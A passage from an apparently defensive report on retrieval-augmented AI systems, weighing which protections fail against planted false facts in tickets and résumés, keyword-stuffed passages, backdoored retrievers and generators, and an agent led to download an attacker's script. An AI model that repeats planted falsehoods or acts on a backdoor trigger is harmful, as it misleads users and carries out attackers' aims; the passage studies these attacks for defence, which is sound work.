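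Separation does not protect against a ticket containing the false statement "The support line changed to this number in May." The statement contains no command, and the generator is supposed to use facts from the passages, so a model that has learned to ignore every planted command will still repeat the number. Barach makes the same distinction for résumés, treating a visible false claim about experience as a problem of truth. The study of real résumés found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than hidden commands. OpenAI compares recognising a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

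A labeller has the same limitation. Putting a ticket in the right field marks it as data, but the labeller may still grade it as relevant if it is stuffed with words from the query or combines a useful fix with a false phone number. False content needs other defences, such as combining separate answers from several passages, as RobustRAG does, or checking phone numbers against the company's own list.

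Changing where text goes in a prompt also cannot repair a model already trained on poisoned data. The retriever selects passages before the generator's prompt is assembled, so a retriever with the grammar backdoor will keep returning planted pages. A backdoored generator may respond to its trigger in a tool result just as it would elsewhere. None of the defences in this section has been tested against such a generator.

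Limits on actions are a partial exception because they work outside the model. A rule that blocks unknown addresses would stop an agent like the one in Hu and colleagues' paper from downloading the attacker's script, whether the command came from a planted ticket or a backdoor in the weights. The backdoor would remain, and the agent could still take any harmful action the rules allow.
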